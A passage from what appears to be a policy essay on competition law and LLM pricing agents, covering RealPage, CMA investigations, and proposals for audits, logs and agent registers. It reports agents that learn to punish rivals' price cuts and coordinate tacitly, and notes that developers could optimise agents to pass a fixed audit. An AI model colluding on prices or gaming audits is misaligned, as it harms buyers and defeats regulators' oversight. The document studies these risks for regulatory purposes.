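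Critics have made a related objection to the RealPage settlement. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement: "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolves its concerns. Hepner's objection concerns landlords that use the same software, and it is harder to apply to two sellers whose agents come from different vendors and have never exchanged anything.

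The main current cases and laws differ in how much they could do about independent agents.

| Case or law | Main concern | Could it reach independent agents? |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement, US | Confidential data and shared software | No, if they use only public prices |
| Hotel investigation, UK | Suspected data sharing through a common vendor | No |
| Rent-setting law, New York | Software that coordinates landlords | Possibly, but only for rents |
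| 2025 antitrust amendment, California | Common pricing algorithms and the rules for starting a case | It could help a case begin, but the plaintiff must still prove an agreement |
| Federal case against Amazon, US | One company's use of pricing algorithms | Possibly |
| Market investigations, UK | Weak competition, whatever its cause | Yes |

The CMA opened its hotel investigation in March 2026. It suspects Hilton, IHG and Marriott of sharing sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. Private claims over RealPage also concern shared information. In October 2026, a judge approved settlements worth about \$360 million between renters and dozens of landlords, according to Monterose's (2026) *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The landlords deny breaking the law, and the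 renters' case against RealPage continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. Several states are also pursuing RealPage and have asked a federal court to reject the company's argument that its settlement with the Justice Department makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, is broader than the settlement because it also covers public data. It restricts software that collects information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. RealPage sued before then, arguing that advice based on public information is speech protected by the First Amendment. A landlord's own LLM agent might fall within the law if it reads several competitors' advertised rents, but a shop's pricing agent would not.

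California's amendment has one rule about common pricing algorithms and another about how to start a case. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* notes that the second rule applies to collusion claims in general and protects plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of a conspiracy. A plaintiff must describe a plausible agreement but doesn't have to rule out independent action at the outset. This matters for access because US plaintiffs usually obtain a company's internal records only after a judge has let the case proceed. A customer who could see only the prices at two shops might then obtain the shops' prompts and logs. But if those records showed that the two agents had merely reacted to each other, the customer would probably still lose at trial.

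The Amazon case suggests a way around the need for an agreement. Riemer and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's action against Amazon, which allegedly used algorithms to try to get competitors to raise their prices. The commission can challenge unfair methods of competition by a single company. However, an LLM agent may keep its own price high without trying to influence anyone, and its owner may not have intended any such influence.

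UK market investigations are the clearest existing route to this access. The CMA separates collusion into four scenarios: companies that use software to carry out an agreement, companies that exchange information through a shared hub, algorithms that react predictably to each other, and autonomous systems that learn to coordinate. Its example of the first is a 2016 case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

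For algorithms that react predictably, the Competition Act applies only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice, which is a looser form of coordination. But the CMA says it may be able to remedy the resulting harm through a market investigation without showing whether the companies reached any understanding. Its point is about predictable algorithms, but the reasoning should also apply to LLM agents that learn to coordinate. However, such an investigation examines and aims to fix a whole market, so it would be a slow and expensive response to two shops with badly designed agents.

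Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices, because it still controls the algorithm. The CMA likewise holds businesses responsible for pricing decisions shaped by AI. Neither position makes tacit collusion unlawful, and the EU's ban on cartels still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

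### Should the law treat agents more strictly than people?

Suppose an authority obtains a shop's agent, simulates a rival's price cut and finds that the agent always punishes it. The shop can reply that a human manager could lawfully respond in the same way. With better access, the authority would then have found the cause of the high price but gained no way to lower it.

Courts already infer secret agreements from indirect evidence, such as market structure and unusual price patterns, and can hear expert testimony about whether those patterns make sense without an agreement. Some lawyers and economists would therefore say that existing law is adequate. Riemer and colleagues reply that innocent causes can also produce high prices and stable market shares. An authority that cannot tell the causes apart will either fail to act or punish lawful sellers.

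Their reply is convincing for price data but less convincing for evidence from the agent itself, which a forced price cut can provide. This supports giving authorities access to agents, but only partly supports creating a new offence, because proving an agreement is a much greater problem under US cartel law than in a UK market investigation.

Another objection is that a stricter rule for software would be unfair. Riemer and colleagues' certification proposal implies that they accept the unequal treatment. They would even presume that a company using a reasoning agent intends to collude unless behavioural tests show otherwise.

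Current evidence does not justify such a broad presumption. Of the nine prompted agents that Tran and Yu tested, only one clearly punished a price cut, and GPT-5 priced almost competitively in *EconEvals*. Many sellers would have to rebut a presumption that is false for their agents. A presumption limited to agents that have already failed a test would be easier to defend.

Pricing agents weaken one traditional reason for leaving tacit collusion alone, which is that courts have no sensible remedy for it. A judge cannot order a manager to forget what a competitor charges, but a company can remove competitors' prices from an agent's prompt or give it a different goal, then repeat the test to see whether the agent's behaviour has changed. An authority could be given the power to order such changes without fining the company for conduct that nobody intended.

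### Failing an audit as an offence

Hartline and colleagues propose a per se rule for their data audit, under which an authority would not have to prove an agreement or analyse the effects in each case. They argue that the rule would not harm the market because every seller could feasibly use an algorithm that passes the audit.

A test of the agent itself could also support a per se rule if every seller's agent took it under the same published protocol. If an authority instead designs inputs for a particular market and interprets the agent's behaviour, its judgement is more like the rule of reason. The fixed protocol is more predictable for companies and easier to apply to many of them, but developers could optimise their agents for it.

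Hartline and colleagues also criticise San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting, which they treat as a per se rule, for excluding software that makes markets more competitive. The ordinance is narrower than their description suggests, because it covers only software that uses competitors' confidential data. Still, their criticism would apply to a ban on all LLM pricing agents, since some of these agents set prices at or below the competitive level.

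The argument that every seller can pass the audit relies on learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees, which LLM agents lack. Sellers with too few records also fail the original audit, so almost every small shop would commit the offence by not selling enough.

Even a much better audit would produce mistakes. If an authority audited 10,000 competing sellers a year with an error rate of 5 per cent, up to 500 of them could fail by chance. Liability would also depend on luck because the data audit is based on one run of an agent, so two shops with the same software could get different results. A failed audit is therefore better suited to triggering a closer test than to establishing liability, with penalties for companies that refuse to change an agent after it fails again.

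### Keeping logs and registering agents

Requiring sellers to keep logs would address the most basic gap in access. For each price, the seller would save the full prompt, including the agent's notes and data, the model's version, settings and reply, the final price, and the resulting sales. An auditor could use this record to rerun a decision, check whether confidential data influenced it, or start a simulation from the agent's actual notes. The calibrated-regret audit would also need the probability of each price and the cost the seller entered.

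The EU's AI Act sets a precedent. It will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Its high-risk uses include pricing life and health insurance but not ordinary retail pricing. Six months might also be too short for a competition case, which could begin years after the prices were set.

Logging could start before researchers agree on the best audit, because an authority can improve its tests later but cannot recover prompts that nobody saved. The log should allow additions but no changes, like the overseer's record in *Institutional AI*, because a seller under investigation would have a reason to edit it.

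A public register would help authorities decide where to look. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that companies disclose their pricing prompts, whether an agent has access to a competitor's information, and whether it operates alongside other agents. A register could also list the vendor and model version, which would show when most sellers in a town rely on the same supplier. Willow Bridge's duty to give 30 days' notice is a small version of this for one landlord.

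Jain and Kiran, two software engineers, base their proposal on a simulation in which Gemini agents controlled two firms that each made two products. The firms divided the products between them after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, and had partly done so after five when it was about dominating the competition. Jain and Kiran plot one ten-round series for each prompt, so chance could explain the difference. Specialising may also have been efficient for each firm. The experiments with prompts P1 and P2 are much better evidence that an auditor needs to see the wording of prompts.

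The authority should receive the prompts in confidence and publish only information such as the vendor's name. If a shop could read that its competitor's agent always matches price cuts, it would have less reason to cut its own price. Jain and Kiran also want clear legal protection for companies whose agents make independent decisions, which would give sellers a reason to register accurately.

### Outside auditors

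An authority with few engineers could accredit private auditors to run the tests. But if sellers chose and paid these auditors, the lenient ones would attract the most business. The RealPage settlement avoids this by having the Justice Department choose the monitor while the company pays. Willow Bridge's internal compliance officer is likely to cost less than RealPage's monitor but is less independent, although the department must approve the appointment.

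An auditor that works for several competitors could itself become a hub for collusion if it used one client's data to advise another. It would see each company's costs, prompts and planned prices, the kind of confidential information at issue in the RealPage and CoStar cases. It would need to keep its clients' records separate and give them test results without pricing advice.

A seller could also build part of the safeguard into its software. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by Chassang and Ortner (2023) for a "pricing wrapper", a program that monitors a pricing algorithm and ensures that the wrapper and algorithm together keep regret low. An authority could then inspect a standard wrapper instead of every company's agent, but it would still have to confirm that the seller was using the wrapper and had given it correct costs.

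### Trade secrets, small sellers and model updates

A prompt may reveal a company's strategy, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that even price probabilities can be sensitive. But most tests do not require the authority to keep a copy of the agent. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a seller could bring its algorithm to the authority's premises or upload it to a cloud service for testing. With a hosted LLM, the seller would upload its prompt, notes and software, and the authority would pay the LLM's developer to run the same model, so the developer would not have to reveal its weights.

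Storing the logs would cost a small seller little. If each prompt and reply together took up 40 kilobytes, an agent that set 1,000 prices a day would produce about 15 gigabytes of logs a year. Neves and Bussmann's simulations suggest that running the tests need not be expensive either. The larger expense would be paying an expert to build a realistic market simulation and interpret the results.

Pricing vendors could pay most of that expense. If 5,000 shops rent the same agent, the vendor could pay for one set of tests and keep all the logs. The authority could then sample individual shops to see how their notes have changed the agent's behaviour. Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, because the only two petrol stations in a town can tacitly collude. A better exemption would spare small companies routine tests but still require them to keep logs.

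A test result applies only to the model version tested, and a developer may replace a hosted model without the seller doing anything. Testing each version before it sets prices would catch new problems, though sellers might postpone useful updates to avoid the cost. Updates can also limit investigations of past conduct. If a developer withdraws a model in March, an authority that opens a case in June can read the logs but cannot test the agent that set the prices by forcing a price cut. To allow such tests, developers would have to keep withdrawn versions for a few years and let authorities run them.
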